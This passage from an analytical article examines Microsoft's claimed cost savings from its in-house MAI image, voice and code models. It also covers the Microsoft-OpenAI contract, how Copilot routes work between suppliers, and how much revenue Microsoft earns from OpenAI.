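GPT-Image-2's quality setting could matter more than anything else in the comparison. OpenAI's list price for a 1024 × 1024 picture is about 21.1 cents at high quality and 5.3 cents at medium. If GPU costs follow the same pattern, medium quality is about 75 percent cheaper than high, and Microsoft could have got most of its saving by switching GPT-Image-2 from high to medium. List prices are a poor guide to GPU costs, so this is only a reason to ask which setting Microsoft used. In September Microsoft AI did name the setting when it reported that MAI-Image-2.6-Flash was 72 percent more efficient than GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. If "efficient" means pictures per GPU,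 the newer model costs 1/1.72, or 58 percent, as much per picture, a saving of 42 percent. That figure is for a different model, so it can't correct the July one.

The hardware is also unknown. In the invented example, the cheaper model made 400 pictures an hour on a GPU that cost $4 an hour. On an older GPU at $2 an hour, it would need to make only 200 for the same cost per picture. Microsoft AI reported in July that its Excel model can run on older Nvidia processors, and the image model may be able to as well. The saving would be real, but part of it would come from the processor's lower price.

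Microsoft's cheaper image models may also produce worse pictures. Office Watch gave every model in the menu the same prompt, a street protest with three signs, each with its own slogan. It judged MAI Image 2.5 Flash fine for product shots and simple backgrounds, but found that it dropped details from complex diagrams and dense text, and sometimes gave people an extra finger. It recommended GPT-Image-2 for slides with a lot of text. The testers also had trouble getting any picture from the Microsoft models because the service kept returning errors. This was one website's experience over a short time, and Microsoft's servers may have been busy. PowerPoint's default setting, "Auto", chooses the model for the user, and Office Watch worried that Microsoft would tilt that choice towards its own cheaper models. If it does, the GPU saving will grow whether or not users get better pictures.

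### Up to 89 percent for voice

Microsoft AI reported an 89 percent drop in cost for MAI-Voice-2-Flash in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, but did not say what the earlier cost was or which model had been used.

VentureBeat put "up to 89% versus OpenAI" in its headline but did not name a competitor for the voice model in the article. The only OpenAI model in Microsoft AI's cost figures is GPT-Image-2, and the 84 percent figure applies to that comparison.

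The comparison may have been with one of OpenAI's speech models. It could also have been with the synthetic voices Microsoft sold for years before the MAI family existed, or with the standard MAI-Voice-2, which Microsoft AI was already building into the same call-centre software in June. MAI-Voice-2 is a less obvious fit, because Flash is supposedly only twice as fast. If that halves the GPU time, the saving would be 50 percent. To reach 89 percent, Microsoft would need something extra, such as serving more calls at once on each GPU.

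Microsoft AI named T-Mobile and EasyJet as customers that use the contact-centre platform. Bloomberg reported, in an article printed by The Star, that the two companies "are now using Microsoft's newest voice-generating AI models in their call centres". Microsoft AI didn't claim that. A company can use the platform to route calls to human staff, or to run automated agents with a different voice. Suleyman came slightly closer to Bloomberg's claim by writing that customers like these build their call-centre agents on the platform, but he didn't say which voice the agents use. T-Mobile or EasyJet may well use the new model, but only a statement from one of them, or a more exact one from Microsoft, would confirm it.

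### Save rates, waiting times and efficiency in OneDrive

Only the OneDrive figures measure what users do. A save rate is presumably the share of AI edits that people keep, though Microsoft AI doesn't define it. Users decide whether to keep each edit. In *Restyle OneDrive images with AI*, the help page for one of OneDrive's editing features, Microsoft advises them to review each result before saving it, and the original photo stays unchanged.

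If users previously saved 400 of every 1,000 edits, a 26 percent increase would bring that to 504, leaving nearly half unsaved. Some of the unsaved edits would be failures, and others would be early attempts by users who preferred a later one. If Microsoft AI meant 26 percentage points, the total would be 660, but the usual reading is a relative increase.

This is better evidence than a blind vote in one respect, because voters don't know the people in the photos. Someone editing a picture of their own daughter will notice if the model has changed her face, and won't save the edited picture.

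The save rate can also rise without any improvement in the model. In an invented example, people save 60 percent of simple repairs and 30 percent of artistic restyles, and repairs make up 30 percent of all edits. The overall save rate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 percent. Microsoft then moves the repair button in OneDrive to a more visible place, and repairs grow to 64 percent of edits. The save rate becomes 0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 30 = 49.2 percent, a relative increase of 26 percent, although users save the same share of repairs and of restyles as before. Product teams often change buttons and menus when they introduce a new model.

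A randomised test would avoid this problem by giving some users the old model and others the new one during the same weeks, with the same buttons. Large software companies run such tests routinely, and Microsoft may have run one here, but the announcement's phrase "since rollout" sounds more like a before-and-after comparison.

P95 latency is the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. In a hypothetical set of 20 edits, twelve take 4 seconds, six take 6 seconds, one takes 12 and one takes 30. Nineteen of the 20, or 95 percent, finish within 12 seconds, so the P95 latency is 12 seconds. If the 12-second edit then takes 9 seconds, the P95 latency falls by 25 percent, even though the other 19 edits, including the 30-second one, take as long as before.

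Engineers watch this number because slow requests annoy people out of proportion to how common they are. It doesn't measure the typical wait, so Microsoft AI's 25 percent drop doesn't mean that a typical edit is a quarter faster. Microsoft AI also doesn't give the starting time, and a drop from 40 seconds to 30 would matter much more to users than one from 4 seconds to 3. The two improvements may be connected, since people who wait less are less likely to give up before they can save anything.

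The last figure changed between the two posts. On July 23 it was "2.5x greater efficiency under medium-utilization production workloads". Utilisation is how busy the GPUs are, and it affects the cost because Microsoft pays for idle GPUs as well as working ones. If efficiency means edits per GPU, a 2.5-fold increase would cut the cost of each edit by 60 percent at medium utilisation. The gain could be different at busier or quieter times.

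On July 29 Suleyman called it "up to 2.5x greater token efficiency", which is a different quantity and a best case. Developers count image tokens in different ways, so a model can use fewer tokens and still need as much processor time. He also left out the latency figure. One of the two posts may contain an error, but readers can't tell which.

24 Канал's *Microsoft MAI-Image, MAI-Voice та MAI-Transcribe забезпечать незалежність від OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report, wrongly described the save rate as the speed at which OneDrive saves edited files, and omitted "up to" from both GPU savings figures.

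### What Microsoft left out

No outside test could replace these data, because they come from real requests, with spelling mistakes and badly lit photos, made by people who want a usable result. Microsoft also sees rare problems that a test of 40 prompts would miss. If a new model kept ruining people's pictures, the save rate should fall within days.

But Microsoft AI published only the results, without the number of edits, the dates, the hardware, any margin of error, or an explanation of how it chose which users got the new model. As VentureBeat pointed out, the company measured everything itself and decided which comparisons to publish.

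The margin of error may be the least of these problems. With 1,000 edits before and 1,000 after, a rise in the save rate from 40 to 50.4 percent would match the reported 26 percent increase, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 39 percent. With a million edits on each side, the interval would shrink to less than half a percentage point either way. OneDrive is big enough that chance probably plays little part. More data wouldn't fix a badly designed comparison, though. If the menu changed along with the model, for example, even a million edits wouldn't show how much of the increase came from the menu.

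In June Microsoft AI described the model's rollout in OneDrive as still under way, so the July figures cover about seven weeks at most. People try new features out of curiosity, and they may save more often or less often once the novelty is gone.

Microsoft AI has given such details before, in the footnotes to *MAI-Image-2-Efficient*, its April launch post for an earlier model. There it listed the test date, the type of GPU (an Nvidia H100) and the image size. It also noted that it had matched the waiting times of the two models it compared, and that results vary with the number of simultaneous requests. A similar footnote in July would have answered half of these questions.

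### Who gets the savings

GPU cost matters so much to Microsoft because, as The Star reports, the company has free access to OpenAI's models but has to supply the computers that run them. Replacing an OpenAI model with one that needs less computing therefore saves Microsoft money.

PowerPoint users pay for a Copilot subscription rather than for each image, and Office Watch notes that the fee covers all four image models in the menu, including the expensive ones. If Microsoft's cost for an edit falls from 6 cents to 1 cent, the subscription price stays the same and Microsoft keeps the 5 cents it saves. The same applies to OneDrive's restyling tool, which Microsoft offers to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers.

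Microsoft could pass the saving on by lowering its prices, allowing more pictures per user, or bringing the features to cheaper plans. It could also spend the money on training new models or report it as profit. Competition may eventually force prices down, but the July announcement contains no price cut for any of these products.

Developers who rent the models in Foundry pay list prices, which Microsoft sets separately. AI Founders' *Microsoft's In-House AI Models Cut Costs Up to 89% Versus OpenAI* (2026) told companies using OpenAI's image or voice models on Azure that "the math is straightforward: 89% cheaper within the same infrastructure contract". The only voice discount Microsoft AI announced in July was 32 percent, relative to its own MAI-Voice-2.

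## Whether Microsoft now relies less on OpenAI

No published figure shows that Microsoft's products use OpenAI's models less overall, and in one important part of Copilot, Microsoft has recently used them more. It has more alternatives than it had in early 2025, and it uses a little less of OpenAI's technology when PowerPoint edits a picture with a Microsoft model instead of GPT-Image-2. Many news reports in 2026 treated changes like this as a break with OpenAI.

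Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI rents an enormous amount of computing power from Microsoft, and that business is growing fast.

### The contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have published summaries of their agreement, but not the contract. Microsoft announced the main terms on October 28, 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Both companies announced an amendment, apparently the latest, on April 27, 2026, in almost identical words (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

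| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | Roughly 27% | Still "a major shareholder" |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's own work | Free to pursue AGI alone or with others | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell its models to developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud, but usually on Microsoft's first |
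| Revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until experts verify AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Revenue share that Microsoft pays OpenAI | Not mentioned | None |

The stake does not seem to have changed since. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* put it at 27 percent in April, and CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's annual filing, gives the same figure for the summer.

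Microsoft has rights to the weights of OpenAI's models (the numbers that training produces) and the code for running them, so it can run the models on its own computers instead of sending every request to OpenAI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends earlier than these rights do, in 2030 at the latest under the October terms.

In October 2025, Microsoft said it could "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that the previous agreement restricted this. The restriction can't have covered every kind of model, because Microsoft had shown its first in-house models two months before. The October terms still limit the size of the training systems Microsoft can use if it develops AGI with OpenAI's technology. This cap applies until AGI arrives and is well above the size of the largest systems at the time. The April statements don't mention the cap or Microsoft's freedom to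 pursue AGI independently, so both presumably still apply.

OpenAI has also been reducing its reliance on Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, discussed the April amendment alongside OpenAI's deals with two of Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI had arranged to run some of its services on Google's cloud, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Once other clouds can sell the same OpenAI models, those models do less to attract customers to Microsoft, so Microsoft benefits more from having a good model of its own.

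Under these terms Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models through the end of 2032, so it has no urgent need to replace OpenAI. It will need either a replacement or a new agreement by then.

### Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot

The only public figure for how much office work has moved to in-house models comes from one anonymous source. In early July, Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (2026) reported that MAI models were completing "tens of thousands" of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook. Both programs had previously relied more on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg added that MAI models still accounted for a small share of Microsoft's AI use. Microsoft declined to comment.

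A rough calculation shows how small the share was. On the July 29 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that customers were paying for more than 30 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the Office programs (Microsoft, 2026). If the user of each seat sent only one prompt a week, 50,000 prompts would be one in 600 of the week's total, and 100,000 would be one in 300. Real users surely send more, so the true share was probably lower.

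That figure may have gone out of date quickly. On July 23, Microsoft AI announced that an in-house model was live in Excel, but did not say how many prompts it handled. The division had started from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a spreadsheet task in Excel, a grader scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely.

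Microsoft AI reported that, based on user feedback, the result was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks". This is weaker evidence than a blind comparison because users judge only the answer they got, without seeing what the other model would have done. If Microsoft sent the easier requests to its own model, that model could earn equal ratings without being equally good. The claim also doesn't cover uncommon tasks, which may well be the hard ones.

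MAI-Code-1-Flash also runs in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, where Microsoft AI says "millions of developers" have used it since June. Programmers accepted its code about 10 percent more often than code from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They were also more likely to come back to it on several days, by 6 percent compared with GPT-5.4 Mini and 11 percent compared with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both of those models are small and cheap, so the results support replacing low-end models. Nadella said GitHub Copilot users also still had OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

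Image generation is the clearest case of Microsoft replacing OpenAI in particular. Bloomberg reported later in July that Microsoft was replacing OpenAI's image models in PowerPoint and Bing, though PowerPoint's menu still offered two of them at the end of the month.

### Free models and expensive ones

Microsoft has a stronger reason to replace Anthropic's models than OpenAI's, because it pays for Anthropic's by use. In 2025, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* reported, citing the news site The Information, that Microsoft would pay to use Anthropic's models in Office through Amazon's cloud, while it used OpenAI's at no extra cost. Bloomberg describes a discount on OpenAI's technology. Both may be describing the same arrangement, since Microsoft pays OpenAI no fee per request but has to supply the computers, and until April it also owed OpenAI a share of revenue.

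In his most quoted remark on the subject, Suleyman told Bloomberg in June, "We pay a lot of money to Anthropic," and added that he wanted to cut and eventually end that spending. He did not set the same goal for OpenAI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request costs Microsoft 10 cents in fees with an Anthropic model, 4 cents in GPU time with an OpenAI model, and 1 cent in GPU time with an in-house model. Moving the request to the in-house model saves 9 cents if it was going to Anthropic's model, but only 3 cents if it was going to OpenAI's. If the in-house model isn't good enough, Microsoft can still save 6 cents by moving the request from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's.

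While GPUs are scarce, OpenAI's models are not really free to Microsoft, because it could sell the GPU time they use to cloud customers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the July call that demand for computing still exceeded supply and that Microsoft quickly sells any capacity it frees. If a cloud customer would pay 8 cents for the GPU time behind the OpenAI request, Microsoft gives up 8 cents by using that time for Copilot. The in-house model needs a quarter of the time, so Microsoft gives up 2 cents, and the saving doubles from 3 cents to 6.

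Microsoft can also cut costs without replacing OpenAI. On its April earnings call, Microsoft said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower costs, citing Copilot's search of company documents and the way its Researcher tool decides how long to reason. Its Maia 200 chip runs both OpenAI and MAI models. Lower spending on GPUs is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft relies less on OpenAI.

### The case for a real move away from OpenAI

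For almost two years, Microsoft has acted as if it were preparing to do without OpenAI, its main supplier. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Quietly Shifts Thousands of Office Prompts to In-House AI* cites reports from March 2025 that Microsoft was testing other companies' models as replacements for OpenAI's in Copilot and training its own. Microsoft introduced its first in-house models in August 2025 and gained the freedom to pursue AGI in October. By July 2026, it was using MAI models for images, speech, code and spreadsheets, and Microsoft AI was extending the method it had used in Excel to Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint.

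On this view, a small share in July 2026 is what one would expect at the start of a big change. A share of one in 600 that doubled every three months would pass one half in a little over two years, long before the licence ends. Microsoft has another motive to rely less on OpenAI, which sells workplace software that competes with Office.

The models that Microsoft AI released on November 17 at Ignite, Microsoft's autumn conference, are the best support for this case. Earlier in-house models mostly competed with small ones. Microsoft AI compares some of the new ones with much stronger rivals:

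| Microsoft's model | Quality, according to Microsoft AI | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-2 | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's | About 40% of GPT-6.1 Sol's |
| MAI-Code-2 | 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's | 5% of Opus 5.5's |
| MAI-Code-2-Flash | Equal to GPT-6 Luna's | 65% of GPT-6 Luna's |
| MAI-Cyber-2-Flash, for computer security | Better than GPT-6 Astra's on one benchmark | Less than 2% of Astra's per task |

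The batch also included the image model MAI-Image-2.7. By then Microsoft AI's website listed MAI-Transcribe-2, a new transcription model, and MAI-Realtime-1, which holds spoken conversations without turning speech into text and back.

"98 percent of the quality" may understate the gap between the two models. If it means 98 percent of the rival's benchmark score, and the cheaper model solves 90 of 100 problems, the rival solves about 92. Those two extra problems could be the ones a customer will pay more to solve. Other customers won't care, and for routine programming a price cut of more than half should matter more than the difference in quality.

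The prices are also those that outsiders pay, so they don't measure what Microsoft saves in its own products, where it pays no fee for OpenAI's models. If MAI-Code-2 costs 40 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent as much as Opus 5.5, Sol costs about an eighth as much as Opus, provided Microsoft AI measured both prices in the same way. Microsoft would then have much more to gain by replacing Opus than by replacing Sol.

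The November releases show that Microsoft can build models for more demanding work, but they are too recent to show whether its product teams will choose them.

### The case that only cheap work has moved

Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* describes small models handling routine email, summaries and spreadsheet work, while OpenAI or Anthropic may still be needed for complex reasoning. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Reportedly Transitioning to In-House AI Models* calls Excel and Outlook sensible places to start, because people's needs there are more limited and easier to understand. It also notes that Microsoft has repeatedly described its own models as less sophisticated than the best outside ones.

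Microsoft has built one of its security products, MDASH, in this way. MDASH is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, information and instructions. Suleyman wrote in July that the in-house model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash "was designed to handle up to 90% of tasks", leaving the exceptionally hard tenth to GPT 5.4. That figure is a design target, and Suleyman did not say how many tasks each model actually handled.

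A model that handles a tenth of the tasks can account for much of the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task costs 1 unit with the small model and 10 with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Out of 100 tasks, the small model's 90 would cost 90 units and GPT 5.4's 10 would cost 100, or 53 percent of the total. GPT 5.4 might account for an even larger share of the value if the hardest security flaws are also the most dangerous. Suleyman reported that the system as a whole took first place on CyberGym, a benchmark for work on software vulnerabilities, so GPT 5.4 may deserve part of the credit.

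Microsoft's autumn releases for its own products fit this pattern too. In September, Quickenden (2026) reported in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had arrived in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and several other parts of Copilot. Microsoft's own models were "coming soon". That seems to conflict with the July announcement that an MAI model was live in Excel. Perhaps users couldn't yet pick that model from the menu, and Copilot used it only when choosing automatically.

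In October, Microsoft's GitHub released Copilot Fusion, which chooses among several models for each programming task. GitHub built it partly to save money, yet Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) describes it as choosing only between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The four it names are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fusion scored 2 points below Anthropic's own programming tool running Opus 5.5, but cost $5.59 per task instead of $11.42.

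The evidence for this reading was strong up to October, but MAI-Code-2 and MAI-Cyber-2-Flash have weakened it. If MAI-Cyber-2-Flash outperforms GPT-6 Astra at a fiftieth of the cost, MDASH may soon not need OpenAI for the hardest tenth of its work. Microsoft hasn't announced such a change.

### Microsoft's own account

Microsoft denies that it is choosing sides. It says a product should use the cheapest model that does the job well enough, whoever made it, and should be able to replace that model at any time.

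To make this possible, Microsoft keeps the harness separate from the model. The product's own software stores the user's documents, earlier conversations and the list of permitted actions, and passes the model only what the task requires. A team can connect another model to the same store without rebuilding the product, but it still has to test the new model, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

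Saving money is only one reason to do this. Suleyman argued that a business must assume any model it depends on could disappear because of a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical change. Nadella pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that a company might need several models to repair the damage one of them had caused. A single model might also refuse to help.

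The history of Copilot best supports this account. *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was unreliable and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for better models. Judson Althoff, the head of Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price because OpenAI's models cost nothing extra. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at Excel calculations and made better-looking slides.

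The same report describes a move in the opposite direction in 2026. OpenAI's models caught up, and Lamanna had Copilot use them more for "agent mode" because Microsoft could run them for free. In agent mode, a model works through a longer task in an Office program. Most Office users now let an automatic router choose the model. The router uses an in-house language model to find the cheapest model that can do the work without a loss of quality.

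That second change fits a policy of picking the cheapest adequate model much better than it fits a plan simply to leave OpenAI. It is also the most direct evidence about OpenAI's share of Copilot's work, and it suggests that OpenAI's share of this feature's work rose during 2026. The evidence is second-hand, though, and The Information's account came partly from Lamanna, who has an interest in presenting his choices as good business.

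Both changes were between outside suppliers. They show that Microsoft can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic and back, which protects it if one company raises its prices or withdraws a model, but not that it could do without both companies. According to Parekh, Microsoft was still on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the same article, also puts the original proposal at $2 billion a year, so there is no sign yet of Suleyman eliminating that cost.

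On July 29 Nadella told investors that "every model is substitutable", while Suleyman wrote the same day that every model "should be substitutable". Suleyman's version is easier to believe, because replacing a model is only useful if the product works about as well afterwards. In July MDASH still used GPT 5.4 for problems that Microsoft's own model was not built to handle.

Microsoft's account is also hard to disprove, because almost any mix of models could be the cheapest adequate one. Microsoft decides what counts as adequate, and customers who pay a fixed subscription can't see what each request costs Microsoft. If the router sent too much work to cheap models, users would get worse answers while Microsoft kept the savings. Office Watch raised the same worry about PowerPoint's automatic setting for pictures.

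### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as well as using them. Its Foundry catalogue still offers GPT-Image-2 alongside Microsoft's own image models, and Nadella counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the suppliers of the catalogue's more than 11,000 models. He said the number of customers building with models from several companies had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Selling OpenAI's models doesn't necessarily make Microsoft dependent on them, but it has little reason to stop, particularly now that it no longer owes OpenAI a revenue share.

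OpenAI's own purchases matter much more. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 30, 2026. This was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue of $331 billion. OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of the year.

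Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the next three months, about 11 percent of its revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). It had averaged $6 billion a quarter over the previous four quarters. Microsoft now earns more from OpenAI than from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services. Hood reported that commercial revenue under contract but not yet earned had grown by 84 percent in a year, to $678 billion. Excluding OpenAI, it grew by 25 percent.

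An analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. The share depends on what counts as AI revenue. For example, an Office subscription that includes Copilot covers both AI and Word. Hood preferred to look at all cloud revenue, nearly 90 percent of which came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models. Both figures can be true because most of Microsoft's cloud business isn't AI.

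In-house models do not reduce Microsoft's dependence on revenue from OpenAI. If OpenAI ran short of money or moved its computing to Amazon, Microsoft would lose revenue even if every prompt in Excel went to an MAI model. Microsoft might then rent the computers to someone else, since demand exceeds supply, but perhaps not for as much.

### Figures that would decide between the readings

The three readings lead to different expectations for OpenAI's share of the work in Microsoft's products, so Microsoft could settle most of the argument by publishing each supplier's share every quarter, with simple and difficult tasks counted separately.

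| Reading | OpenAI's share of simple tasks | OpenAI's share of difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft is leaving OpenAI | Falls steadily | Falls later, even when OpenAI's models improve |
| Only cheap work is moving | Falls steadily | Stays high, unless Anthropic takes some of it |
| Microsoft uses the cheapest adequate model | Rises or falls as models and costs change | Rises or falls as models and costs change |

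The unit of measurement would matter. A count of requests would make the small models look more important than they are, as in the MDASH example. It might also include the router's own model, which handles every automatic request but only to pass it on. A breakdown of payments would show billions of dollars for Anthropic and almost nothing for OpenAI, even if OpenAI's models handled most of the workload. GPU hours would be a good measure for OpenAI's and Microsoft's models but would miss any Anthropic models that run on another company's cloud. A reader would need at least both requests and costs.

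Microsoft doesn't appear to publish any of these shares. Its filings now disclose what it earns from OpenAI, and Nadella gave savings for individual products on the July call, but neither shows how much of Copilot's work each supplier does. No one has published a newer count of prompts than Bloomberg's, so outsiders can't tell whether in-house models handle a larger share of prompts in Excel and Outlook than they did in July.

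For now, they can watch which models Microsoft puts into its own products. Copilot Fusion, which looks for the cheapest adequate model, came out three weeks before MAI-Code-2. If MAI-Code-2 is nearly as good as Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the price, Copilot Fusion should soon be using it. If GitHub leaves it out for another six months, the most likely explanation is that the model does worse on real programming tasks than in Microsoft AI's comparison.
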